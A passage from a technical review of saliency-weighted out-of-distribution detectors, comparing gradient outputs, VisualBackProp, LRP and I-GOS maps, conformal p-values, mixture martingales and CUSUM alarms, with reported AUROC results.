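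Either of two small changes avoids this. The first leaves the normalised weights unsquared, as in $\sum_i \tilde{w}_i(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$. The second keeps the square but divides the weights by $\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$, so that the squared weights add up to 1. With either change, the score is a weighted average of the squared errors, and the image above scores 0.01 whatever its map.

### Softmax score, its logarithm or the logit

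Saturation comes from the softmax function, so another way out might be to differentiate a different output. Write $c$ for the contrast between the predicted class and its rivals, the bracket in the formula for the softmax gradient:

$$c = \nabla f_y - \sum_{k \neq y} \alpha_k \nabla f_k$$

The gradients of the softmax score and of its logarithm are then

$$\nabla S_y = S_y(1 - S_y)\,c, \qquad \nabla \log S_y = (1 - S_y)\,c$$

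The gradients of the softmax score $S_y$ and of its logarithm differ only by the factor $S_y$, which is the same for every feature, so they agree exactly after normalisation. Without normalisation, both vanish as $S_y$ approaches 1, so taking the logarithm does not solve the problem. The predicted class of a ten-class classifier always has a softmax score of at least 0.1, so the two gradients never differ by more than a factor of ten. In the example, multiplying the coefficients by four lowers the score based on the logarithm by a factor of about 175,000, slightly more than without the logarithm.

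Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, tried the logarithm of the softmax score in some preliminary tests and, with few exceptions, saw no noticeable difference from the softmax score itself. In their published illustration, the two gave nearly the same Grad-CAM maps, but different maps for a variant that adds up gradients over a series of intermediate images. Both results follow from the formulas. The factor $S_y$ is the same for all features in a single gradient, but it varies between the images in a series and so changes how much each one contributes to the sum.

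The logit $f_y$ has no softmax to saturate, which makes it look like the better choice. But its gradient has a defect of its own, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, state in general form. Take any differentiable function $g(x)$ and add it to every logit:

$$\tilde{f}_k(x) = f_k(x) + g(x) \quad \text{for every class } k$$

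Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit doesn't change the network's predictions or its confidence on any input, because the softmax scores depend only on differences between logits. But it changes the logit gradient from $\nabla f_y$ to $\nabla f_y + \nabla g$, and $\nabla g$ can be anything. Wang and Wang's argument about a linear classifier is a special case.

Adding $g$ does not change the softmax gradient. The contrast $c$ changes by $\nabla g - \sum_{k \neq y} \alpha_k \nabla g$, which is zero because the $\alpha_k$ sum to 1. The factor in front of $c$ depends only on $S_y$, which also stays the same.

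Let the example's two logits be $f_1 = 2x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and $f_2 = 0$, and add $10x_3$ to both. The prediction still doesn't depend on $x_3$, but the gradient of $f_1$ changes from $(2, 0.5, 0)$ to $(2, 0.5, 10)$, which normalises to $(0.16, 0.04, 0.80)$. The weighted score rises from 0.0256 to 0.41, and nearly all of it comes from $x_3$.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, applied this manipulation to the image classifier VGG19. They summed the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits then highlighted the top left corner, whether the target class was a football, a dog or a "maze" of lines drawn on grass. Maps computed from the softmax scores didn't change. Further training wouldn't repair the altered network, because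 the loss depends only on the softmax scores, so its derivative with respect to the added term is zero.

For the same reason, ordinary training doesn't determine the part that all the logits share. Lerma and Lucas point out that two equally good training runs could produce models with the same predictions but opposite rankings of two features by logit gradient. They also show that the softmax gradient of the correct class captures a feature's whole effect on the training loss, while the gradient of that class's logit captures only part of it.

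These arguments show what can happen, but not how large the common part is in a typical network. In Wang and Wang's bird photographs, the logit maps of two species looked much alike, which suggests that the common part is often large. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) gives a theorem consistent with this. The softmax version of Grad-CAM is a weighted sum of the differences between the target class's logit map and that of each other class, so regions that belong to another class tend to cancel.

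*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) compared logits and softmax scores as the output for several families of importance maps. The performance of gradient-based methods fluctuated a lot between the two, and logits were better at localising the relevant region. This is evidence against the view that logit gradients are meaningless. They have an arbitrary component in principle, but in ordinary networks that component may still happen to follow the object.

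Srinivas and Fleuret point out that each logit can be read as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density for images of that class. Under this reading, the logit gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of the class, not which changes would distinguish it from other classes. This could be an advantage for OOD detection. Wheels are typical of both cars and trucks, so the logit gradient could give them weight where the softmax gradient gives none.

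But the density hidden in an ordinary classifier seems to be poor. When Srinivas and Fleuret added noise to CIFAR-100 photographs, their standard network assigned the noisy images a higher density than the originals. They then trained other networks with a penalty that improves the hidden density. When they set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's average value, these networks' accuracy held up better than the standard network's. The new networks' gradients were even better than the standard network's own at finding pixels that the standard network could do without. So the typicality reading has some support, but a detector that relied on it would need a specially trained classifier, and in this experiment the training lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%.

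A fourth output avoids both saturation and the arbitrary common part. The contrast $c$ is itself a gradient, that of the log-odds of the predicted class:

$$\log \frac{S_y}{1 - S_y} = f_y - \log \sum_{k \neq y} e^{f_k}$$

The table applies all four outputs to the example, with $f_2 = 0$.

| Output | Score, original coefficients | Score, coefficients × 4 | Normalised score, both cases | Does adding $g$ to every logit change the map? |
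|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.00079 | 0.0000000053 | 0.0256 | No |
| Logarithm of softmax score | 0.00092 | 0.0000000053 | 0.0256 | No |
| Logit | 0.16 | 2.56 | 0.0256 | Yes |
| Log-odds | 0.16 | 2.56 | 0.0256 | No |

The log-odds gradient also depends on scale. Without normalisation, it makes the more confident classifier's score sixteen times higher, so it still needs normalising to remove the effect of confidence. Once normalised, it has exactly the same pattern as the softmax gradient.

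Computing the log-odds directly from the logits avoids a rounding error. Neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds the top softmax score to exactly 1 when the predicted logit leads its rivals by more than about 17. The usual backpropagation formula then computes $1 - S_y$ as zero and drops the term $\nabla f_y$, leaving only tiny terms from the rival classes. Normalisation scales these up into a full-sized map with the wrong pattern. The log-odds calculation keeps $\nabla f_y$ because it never subtracts a rounded score from 1.

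Srinivas and Fleuret have a related worry. They expect noise from training to easily dominate the gradient of the loss for confident inputs, because that gradient is almost zero. If the noise is in the logits, the factor $1 - S_y$ shrinks it along with the signal, and normalisation restores both in their original proportions. Noise that enters later, such as rounding error, is not shrunk by this factor, so normalisation leaves it larger relative to the signal.

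They also show that a gradient unaffected by adding a common function can still be altered by other changes. Adding a small, rapid wave $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to the loss changes it by at most $\epsilon$, but can change each derivative by as much as $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 1000$, changing the loss by at most 0.001 can shift a derivative by 1.

Lerma and Lucas generally favour gradients taken after the softmax, but they make an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients, which may do better with logits. The plain input gradient is one of these methods. In a detector, though, normalisation corrects most of the vanishing and keeps the immunity, so the normalised softmax gradient, or better the normalised log-odds gradient, seems preferable to the logit gradient. The 2021 formula of Cai and colleagues uses the right output in this respect but does not normalise the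 gradient. In 2022, members of the same group published two detectors with weighted errors. Both normalise, on the ground that total contributions differ between inputs, and both replace the gradient with other kinds of map.

### VisualBackProp

Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, developed a map at Nvidia for checking what networks that steer cars respond to. It uses the feature maps of a convolutional network, the grids of activations that each layer computes. Deep layers have coarse grids that contain mostly relevant information, and shallow layers have fine grids with much that is irrelevant. The method combines them:

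1. Average all the feature maps of each layer into one grid.
2. Enlarge the deepest grid to the size of the grid before it, and multiply the two cell by cell.
3. Repeat with the next layer up until the grid is as large as the input, then rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

In VisualBackProp, a pixel is bright only if the activations above it are strong at every depth. Despite its name, the method passes back activation values, not derivatives, so softmax saturation doesn't affect it. It takes less computation than a forward pass and works whether the network outputs a steering angle or a class.

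Bojarski and colleagues prefer activation values to gradients because a feature with a large gradient may contribute little to the output. They define a pixel's contribution as a sum over all paths from the pixel to the last convolutional layer, taking into account the strength of every connection. They prove that VisualBackProp computes a similar sum from the activations alone. The terms it leaves out differ from path to path, so the method simplifies their measure rather than just rescaling it.

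A larger gap is that the method leaves out the fully connected layers. In most networks of this type, these layers follow the last convolutional layer and turn the features into a prediction. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) uses the map but concedes that, because of this omission, it is hard to say that the map truly shows the region behind the output. The method has no step for choosing a class, so a digit gets the same map for "4" as for "9". Replacing the fully connected layers with new ones for a different task wouldn't change the map.

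### Maps as inputs to another network

In *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019) compute a VisualBackProp map for each road photograph and give it to an autoencoder in place of the photograph. The autoencoder learns to copy the maps of familiar roads, and a poor copy signals an unfamiliar one. Since the map isn't used as a weight, there is nothing to square, and the only normalisation is scaling the pixels to the range from 0 to 1.

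A saliency-weighted reconstruction error measures whether the photograph is unusual where the map is bright, whereas the autoencoder of Chen and colleagues receives only the map and so measures whether the map itself is unusual. An odd object that leaves the map looking normal therefore has no effect on the result, even if an autoencoder given the photograph would have reconstructed the object badly.

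They also replace the squared error with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images by brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for a perfect match. In their example, they add noise to one copy of a photograph and brighten another. The squared errors are almost equal, at 91.7 and 90.6, but the SSIM is 0.64 for the noisy copy and 0.98 for the brighter one. A change of lighting therefore has little effect on a detector that uses SSIM, which is sensible if the steering network still works well under the new lighting.

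The following year, Chen, Yoon and Shao dropped reconstruction in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*. A second network takes the VisualBackProp map and ten numbers from the steering network's last hidden layer, and learns to predict how far the steering angle will be from the correct one. This predicted error is the novelty score. The ten numbers come from the fully connected layers, so they supply some of the information that VisualBackProp leaves out.

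The second network needs examples of bad steering to learn from. Chen and colleagues create them by shifting each pixel by 0.02 in the direction that increases the steering error, which changes the prediction without changing the picture much. They use the gradient here to make training examples, not as a map of importance. Unlike an autoencoder, this approach also requires the correct steering angle for every training image.

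### Maps as weights and masks

Cai and Koutsoukos return to weighting the reconstruction error. For an image with height $H$, width $W$ and $C$ colour channels, their score is

$$\frac{1}{HWC} \sum_{h,w,c} s_{h,w}\,(x_{h,w,c} - \hat{x}_{h,w,c})^2$$

The map $s$ has one weight per position, shared across the colour channels, and the weights sum to 1. The formula squares the errors but not the weights, so a concentrated map gets no automatic advantage over a diffuse one.

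Cai and Koutsoukos also build a version without reconstruction. It uses a deep support vector data description (SVDD) network, which learns to place familiar inputs close to a fixed centre point. The distance from the centre is the nonconformity score. The detector uses the map as a mask, multiplying each pixel by its weight before passing the image to the SVDD network. They train the network on masked images too. An unusual map can therefore raise the score even if the photograph is ordinary.

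Cai and Koutsoukos compute the map with either VisualBackProp or I-GOS (integrated-gradients optimised saliency). I-GOS searches for the mask that lowers the classifier's score the most when applied to the image. For a network that outputs a number, such as a distance, they look for the mask that changes the number the most. An I-GOS map therefore estimates the effect of removing parts of the image, rather than the output's sensitivity to them.

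Gradients guide the search for a mask, but the finished map is not itself a gradient. Integrated gradients average the derivatives over a series of images between the original and a baseline, such as a blurred copy. If the original and the baseline have different softmax scores, the score must change somewhere between them, even if it is flat at the original, so the average is less likely to vanish. The method requires a repeated search instead of one backward pass, and its result depends on what replaces the removed pixels.

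### Layer-wise relevance propagation

In the other 2022 detector, Cai and colleagues take the weights from layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. This method starts with the prediction and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until every input feature has a share. In its basic form, a neuron $j$ with relevance $R_j$ passes it on to the neurons $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

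$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of its connection to neuron $j$. Apart from bias terms, the total stays the same from layer to layer.

LRP measures how much each input contributes to the output, while the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each input. In the example, LRP splits the logit difference of 2.5 at $x = (1, 1, 1)$ into 2 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. Normalising these gives 0.8 and 0.2, the same weights as the gradient. If $x_1$ is only 0.1, its contribution falls to 0.2 and the LRP weights become 0.29 and 0.71, but the gradient weights stay the same because the gradient's direction does not change.

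The basic rule gives no relevance to a feature whose value is 0, which can make a detector miss errors. When the encoder mistakes a 4 for a 9, the reconstruction has an extra stroke where the input pixels are black. If black is coded as 0, those pixels get no weight, and the detector leaves out the reconstruction error that should reveal the mistake.

With some methods, the saliency map also depends on how pixel values are coded. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two digit classifiers with identical predictions, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The plain gradient gave the same map for both, but LRP with zero as its reference point gave different ones. Other propagation rules and reference points can avoid this, so it helps to check which rule the software applies before using LRP weights.

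Cai and colleagues divide the relevances by their sum and then compute $\|r \cdot (x - \hat{x})\|^2$, which squares the weights. This combination favours concentrated maps, as in the example with 784 pixels. Relevances can also be negative, so their sum can be close to zero. For example, relevances of 3 and −2.9 add up to 0.1, and dividing by that gives weights of 30 and −29. Dividing by the sum of absolute values is safer.

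### The choices side by side

| Detector | Map | Is the map a gradient? | How the map enters the score | Weights squared? | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, 2021 | Derivative of the softmax score | Yes | Multiplies the reconstruction error | Yes | None |
| Chen and colleagues, 2019 | VisualBackProp | No | Replaces the photograph as the autoencoder's input | No weights | Pixels scaled to 0–1 |
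| Chen and colleagues, 2020 | VisualBackProp | No | Input to a network that predicts the steering error | No weights | Map scaled to 0–1 by VisualBackProp |
| Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022, autoencoder | I-GOS or VisualBackProp | No, though I-GOS uses gradients in its search | Multiplies the squared reconstruction error | No | Sum of the map |
| Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022, SVDD | I-GOS or VisualBackProp | No, though I-GOS uses gradients in its search | Masks the input | No weighted error | Sum of the map |
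| Cai and colleagues, 2022 | LRP | No | Multiplies the reconstruction error | Yes | Sum of the relevances |

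## Setting the alarm threshold

Whichever map supplies the weights, the detector needs a threshold above which a nonconformity score triggers an alarm. A raw score means little by itself, so Cai and colleagues compare each new score with the scores of familiar inputs. They use inductive conformal anomaly detection, which Laxhammar's *Anomaly Detection* presents as needing less computation than a related algorithm.

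### From a score to a p-value

The method has five steps, and the first three happen before the detector goes into use:

1. Split the training data at random into a proper training set and a calibration set.
2. Train the network on the proper training set only.
3. Compute and store the nonconformity score of every calibration example.
4. Score each new input in the same way, and count the calibration scores that are at least as large.
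5. Convert the count into a p-value, and raise an alarm if it is at or below a chosen level.

With $n$ calibration scores $A_1, \dots, A_n$ and a new score $A$, the standard formula, as given by Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, is

$$p = \frac{|\{i : A_i \ge A\}| + 1}{n + 1}$$

Suppose there are 999 calibration scores and 4 of them are at least as large as the new input's score. The p-value is then $(4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005$, where the 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the new input's own score. This p-value means that a familiar input would get a score this high at most once in 200 times, not that this input has a 0.5% chance of being familiar.

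Cai and colleagues leave out the added ones and compute $4/999 \approx 0.004$. The difference is small here, but it matters when the new score exceeds every calibration score, because the standard formula then gives 0.001 and theirs gives 0. With an alarm level of 0.0001, their formula raises an alarm for one familiar input in a thousand, ten times the intended rate. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) objects to the same shortcut in another kind of test, where it makes most published p-values too small by about one divided by the number of permutations.

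Zeros are more common with small calibration sets. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) tested a self-driving controller with only 127 calibration images. With 127 images, the lowest p-value the standard formula can give is 1/128, or about 0.008, so a detector with an alarm level of 0.005 would never raise an alarm. This limit is reasonable because so few images provide little evidence about rare scores.

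Two misprints could mislead anyone implementing the method. The text of the 2021 paper by Cai and colleagues correctly treats a p-value below the threshold as a sign of an OOD input, but the printed algorithm raises the alarm when the p-value is above it. With a threshold of 0.005, that version would flag about 99.5% of familiar inputs and pass the most unusual ones. The p-value formula in the 2022 paper by Cai and Koutsoukos divides by the size of the whole training set (8,160 training images plus 2,040 calibration images), so no p-value could exceed 0.2. The paper's algorithm listings correctly divide by the size of the calibration set.

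### The guarantee on false alarms

For a familiar input and any alarm level $r$,

$$P(p \le r) \le r$$

If the new input comes from the same distribution as the 999 calibration examples, the 1,000 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score therefore has a 5 in 1,000 chance of being among the five highest, and ties can only lower the chance of an alarm. This holds regardless of the shape of the distribution or the quality of the network.

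Calibration requires a scoring function that stays fixed across the calibration examples and the new input. If the autoencoder had trained on the calibration examples, it would reconstruct them unusually well, and new inputs of a familiar kind would look strange by comparison. An engineer who tries several saliency maps and keeps the one that gives the neatest calibration scores breaks the same condition. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that some detectors in a popular software library are unsuitable because their scores don't come from a fixed function after training.

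Differentiating the predicted class's score both during calibration and on new inputs keeps the gradient weights consistent. Calibration examples have correct labels and new inputs don't, so it would be easy to use the correct class's score during calibration and the predicted class's score afterwards. These are scores for different classes whenever the classifier is wrong.

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn. The false-alarm rate varies from one set to another, following a beta distribution if the scores have no ties. With 999 calibration scores and an alarm level of 0.5%, the rate averages 0.5%, but it exceeds 0.75% for about 13% of calibration sets and 1% for about 3% of them. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) provides a correction that makes the p-values valid for at least a chosen share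 of calibration sets, such as 90%. The correction makes the detector somewhat less sensitive because it raises the p-values. With 1,000 calibration scores, for example, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038.

The guarantee also fails if familiar inputs change after calibration. If only the frequency of each kind of input changes, giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble current conditions can restore the guarantee. Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that this reweighting cannot help with inputs outside the range of the calibration data. If a 7 on a coloured background should pass as familiar, the calibration set has to include digits on coloured backgrounds.

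### What an unfaithful map costs

The scoring function is fixed, as required, even though the gradient saliency map differs for every input. After training, the same procedure turns any input into a gradient, a reconstruction and a score. The proof uses only the ranks of these scores, so it holds however badly the gradient identifies the features the classifier uses.

If an engineer replaces the gradient with a fixed pattern of random weights, a detector with an alarm level of 0.5% still flags at most 0.5% of familiar inputs on average, but the number of OOD inputs it catches may change. If the OOD inputs' scores under the random weights have the same distribution as those of familiar inputs, the detector flags only about 0.5% of the OOD inputs too.

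Saturation can make detection worse than chance, because it pushes the unnormalised scores of confidently classified OOD images close to zero. Nearly every calibration score is then larger, so these images get p-values close to 1. The detector could flag OOD images less often than familiar ones and still satisfy the guarantee.

With a bad saliency map, the detector misses more out-of-distribution inputs, but its false-alarm rate stays close to the chosen level. Random weights would achieve that rate too, so it is no evidence that the map is faithful.

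### One reconstruction compared with an average

To make the detector more robust, Cai and colleagues combine the scores of a new input's $N$ reconstructions in one of two ways. The simpler is to average the scores and compute one p-value from the average. But each calibration example gets only one reconstruction, so the detector compares averages with single scores, and the two have different distributions even when every input is familiar.

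If the alarm threshold is set on single scores but applied to averages, the detector usually raises too few alarms, because averaging removes some of the noise. Suppose the typical score varies between familiar inputs with a standard deviation of 1, and each reconstruction adds independent noise that also has a standard deviation of 1. If both are normally distributed, single scores have a standard deviation of 1.41 and averages of ten have one of 1.05. A threshold that gives false alarms for 5% of familiar inputs with single scores then gives them for only 1.3% with averages, and the detector will probably miss some OOD inputs that it could have caught.

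The false-alarm rate can also exceed the alarm level. Suppose one reconstruction in a hundred fails and scores 100, while all the others score 0. About 1% of the calibration scores are then 100. For 9.6% of familiar inputs, at least one of the ten reconstructions fails, which makes the average at least 10 and the p-value about 0.01. An alarm level of 2% therefore gives a false-alarm rate of 9.6%.

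Also averaging ten reconstructions of every calibration example would restore the guarantee. This takes ten times as much reconstruction work during calibration but doesn't increase the time needed for a new input.

### The mixture martingale

The other way is to compute a p-value $p_k$ for each reconstruction and combine the p-values through an imaginary bet that they will be small. The bet starts with 1 unit of capital, and each p-value $p$ multiplies the capital by $\varepsilon p^{\varepsilon - 1}$, where $\varepsilon$, between 0 and 1, sets how aggressive the bet is. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it.

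The bet is fair if p-values are uniform between 0 and 1, because the average of $\varepsilon p^{\varepsilon - 1}$ over that range is exactly 1. A process whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. Since nobody knows the best $\varepsilon$ in advance, the simple mixture martingale averages over all of them:

$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{k=1}^N \varepsilon\, p_k^{\varepsilon - 1}\, d\varepsilon$$

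The table shows the result for ten reconstructions that all have the same p-value.

| Each of the ten p-values | $M$ | Natural logarithm of $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | −1.6 |
| 0.1 | 38 | 3.6 |
| 0.01 | 180 million | 19.0 |
| 0.001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 37.6 |

A single p-value of 0 makes the product infinite for every $\varepsilon$ below 1, so $M$ is infinite too. This is the main practical drawback of leaving out the added ones. If one reconstruction of a familiar digit scores higher than the whole calibration set, the detector raises an alarm at any threshold, even if the other nine p-values are all 1.

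When the p-values are independent and uniform, $M$ rarely becomes large. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a gambler in a fair game ever multiplies the starting capital by $c$ is at most $1/c$. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses this bound to set an alarm threshold for a stream of data. If the alarm is raised when $M$ reaches 100, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the stream.

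Cai and colleagues expect the martingale to work better than the average score because it enlarges the gap between familiar and OOD inputs, but a larger gap doesn't by itself improve AUROC, which depends only on how the inputs are ranked. For a fixed $N$, $M$ depends only on the product of the p-values and rises as that product falls, so it ranks inputs exactly as the geometric mean of their p-values would. Any gain over the average score comes from averaging the logarithms of p-values instead of the scores, which limits the influence of a single very poor reconstruction.

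The mixture martingale also bets only on small p-values. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (2012) notes that it cannot be expected to grow when p-values cluster anywhere but near 0. With saturated weights, though, a run of OOD images could produce p-values near 1. Vovk and colleagues use a martingale that could detect such a run because it divides its capital between betting on small p-values, betting on large ones and not betting. *Betting on Moments* (2026) develops further martingales of this type.

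### Ten reconstructions of one input

The $N$ p-values for a single input are not independent. In 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos argued that the p-values were independent and uniform because the ten reconstructions are exchangeable. They withdrew the claim in 2022, noting that the reconstructions all depend on the same input and don't come from the distribution of the calibration data. They still expected a familiar input to have large p-values.

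That expectation is too optimistic. About one familiar input in a hundred has a p-value below 0.01 on its first reconstruction. If the input is unusual in some harmless way, its other nine reconstructions will probably have small p-values too, and the martingale multiplies all ten as if they came from ten different inputs.

In the extreme case, the ten reconstructions are identical and have the same p-value. $M$ then exceeds 100 whenever that p-value is below about 0.083, which happens for 8% of familiar inputs. Ville's inequality would have limited this to 1%. Real reconstructions vary somewhat, so the true rate for a given network depends on how much.

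P-values also depend on each other because they share a calibration set. Bates and colleagues show that this can inflate the error rate of Fisher's combination test, a standard method that also relies on the product of the p-values. With three times as many test inputs as calibration examples, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly rejects familiar data 20.5% of the time. The effect is negligible for ten p-values and 2,040 calibration images, because the correlation between two p-values is then only 1/2,042. The dependence that comes from sharing one input is a much bigger problem.

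There are simple repairs. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), doubling the average of several p-values gives a valid p-value, so ten p-values that average 0.004 support a combined value of 0.008. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, convert each p-value separately into a bet and average the payoffs, which is valid under any dependence. The mixture for a single p-value is

$$\int_0^1 \varepsilon p^{\varepsilon - 1}\, d\varepsilon = \frac{1 - p + p \ln p}{p\,(\ln p)^2}$$

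This is about 4.5 when $p = 0.01$, so ten such p-values have an average payoff of 4.5. The product formula gave 180 million for the same evidence.

Both repairs are cautious because they allow for the worst possible dependence. A less conservative option is to treat $M$ as a nonconformity score, which requires a second calibration set of familiar inputs. The engineer computes $M$ for each input in this second set, using the first set to obtain the p-values, and ranks the $M$ of each new input among the results. The original guarantee then applies, because the same dependence affects the familiar inputs and the new one.

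### Correlated video frames

In the braking simulation that Cai and Koutsoukos used, a camera supplies 20 frames per second. At that rate, an alarm level of 0.005 would produce a false alarm every ten seconds on average, so a detector for video has to combine evidence from many frames. But neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so if one familiar frame has a high score, the next probably will too.

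Cai and Koutsoukos shuffle the training data before splitting it. This makes the training and calibration frames exchangeable with each other, but it cannot remove the correlation between frames of a new drive. Shuffling could also do harm if frames from one drive end up on both sides of the split. The autoencoder would then have trained on near-copies of the calibration frames, and its errors on them would be smaller than on a new drive. Assigning each drive entirely to one side avoids this.

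Cai and Koutsoukos also recognised in 2020 that a martingale computed over a whole drive would keep growing even on familiar frames. For their SVDD detector, which has no reconstructions to sample, they therefore compute the martingale over a sliding window of recent frames. In 2022, they chose a window of ten frames because the average correlation between scores fell below 0.1 at longer time scales. Adjacent frames may still be dependent despite this low average, and they acknowledge that the p-values within the window may not be independent or uniform.

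### The cumulative-sum detector

The autoencoder version computes $M_t$ from the ten reconstructions of frame $t$ and then accumulates evidence over time with a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) detector, a method that goes back to Page's work on quality control in 1954. It starts at $S_0 = 0$ and updates a running total:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + \log M_t - \delta)$$

The detector raises an alarm when the running total $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The constant $\delta$ pulls the total back towards zero during ordinary driving. Cai and Koutsoukos write $M_t$ in the formula but use its logarithm in the experiments. With $M_t$ itself, one frame whose p-values are all 0.01 would add 180 million to the total and trigger an alarm at once.

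One of their settings is $\delta = 6$ and $\tau = 156$. Suppose a single frame has ten p-values of 0.001. With natural logarithms, the total jumps to $37.6 - 6 = 31.6$, well short of the threshold. If the following frames have p-values of 0.5, each lowers the total by 7.6, and it returns to zero after five frames. If the p-values instead drop to 0.01 and stay there, each frame adds $19.0 - 6 = 13.0$, and the alarm comes at the twelfth frame, after 0.6 seconds.

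The CUSUM detector responds only to oddities that persist. In one simulated drive, the autoencoder failed to reproduce a speed-limit sign, and the p-values fell while the sign was in view and recovered once the car had passed it. A CUSUM accumulates evidence over a sequence of inputs, so it has no use for a single photograph, and Cai and colleagues did not use one in their 2021 image experiments.

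A martingale that runs without interruption becomes slow to raise an alarm, because the gambler's capital shrinks on familiar data. When $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it shrinks by an average factor of $e^{-0.193}$ per p-value. After 1,000 familiar observations, it would typically take about 123 p-values of 0.01 to raise the capital to 100. Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues (2017) prevent this in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* by resetting the capital to 1 whenever it would fall below 1, so that three p-values of 0.01 are enough.

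Volkhonskiy and colleagues concede that the reset invalidates the original guarantee. Vovk and colleagues give a different guarantee: if the data are exchangeable and the threshold on the capital is $c$, the expected number of observations before a false alarm is at least $c$. At 20 frames per second, a threshold of 100 guarantees an average of only five seconds or more before a false alarm, so a CUSUM needs a much higher threshold than a plain martingale. The higher threshold need not delay detection much. Vovk and colleagues tested both methods on measurements of white wines followed by red ones, using the errors of a random forest that predicted wine quality. The plain martingale with a threshold of 100 took a median of 70 red wines to raise the alarm, and the CUSUM with a threshold of 10,000 took 68.

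Neither guarantee applies in the braking simulation. With five reconstructions per frame and $\tau = 42$, Cai and Koutsoukos had two false alarms in 108 familiar drives of a few seconds each. If the p-values had been independent and uniform, the expected time to a false alarm would have been at least $e^{42}$ frames, or more than a billion years of driving. They chose $\delta$ and $\tau$ by searching for settings that gave few false alarms and short delays in trial runs, which included OOD drives, rather than deriving them from conformal theory.

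Calibrating on whole drives would recover a guarantee about false alarms. An engineer could fix $\delta$ in advance, record the highest value of $S_t$ in each of 99 familiar drives, and raise an alarm only when $S_t$ in a new drive exceeds all 99 values. If the drives are exchangeable, the chance of any false alarm in another familiar drive is at most 1 in 100, however strongly the frames within each drive are correlated.

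## Measuring whether the weights improve detection

A calibrated detector keeps its false-alarm rate with any weights, even random ones, so gradient weights are only worth using if they help it catch more out-of-distribution inputs. The direct test is to score the same inputs with and without the weights. Cai and colleagues did this in 2021 and found no clear improvement from the weights.

### Plain and weighted errors in the 2021 experiments

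The table gives their AUROCs for both ways of combining ten reconstructions, the average score and the martingale. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. For the six-class rows, they picked six classes at random, trained on those and treated the other four as OOD.

| Familiar data | OOD data | Plain, average | Weighted, average | Plain, martingale | Weighted, martingale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
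| MNIST | MNIST on coloured backgrounds | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Six MNIST digits | Other four digits | 0.943 | 0.940 | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| Six SVHN digits | Other four digits | 0.840 | 0.829 | 0.847 | 0.821 |
| Six CIFAR-10 classes | Other four classes | 0.692 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.690 |
| Gearbox, low load | Gearbox, high load | 0.682 | 0.674 | 0.693 | 0.681 |

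In the first two rows, the plain error already detects almost perfectly, so the weights could improve little. The coloured digits are still informative, because a map that gave the background no weight would have missed them, whereas the weighted error caught nearly all of them. This may be because a gradient is rarely exactly zero, and a coloured background probably causes large errors at hundreds of pixels, which can make up for small weights. The classifier may also have been less confident on these images, which would enlarge every weight. Both explanations could hold even if the map had not found the digit.

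In the other four rows, the weighted score is lower in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is CIFAR-10 with the martingale, where it is higher by 0.007. The average difference is −0.008 and the largest is −0.026.

This is weak evidence that the weights do harm. If they made no difference and the eight comparisons were independent, seven or more losses would occur 3.5% of the time. But the average and the martingale summarize the same kind of score on the same data, so the number of independent comparisons is closer to four than eight. Cai and colleagues also report no repeated runs, and ordinary choices can move an AUROC by more than 0.008. In the related autoencoder they tested in 2022, using ten reconstructions instead of one raised the plain error's AUROC on unknown digits from 0.852 to 0.878. The choice of which digits to leave out could easily matter as much.

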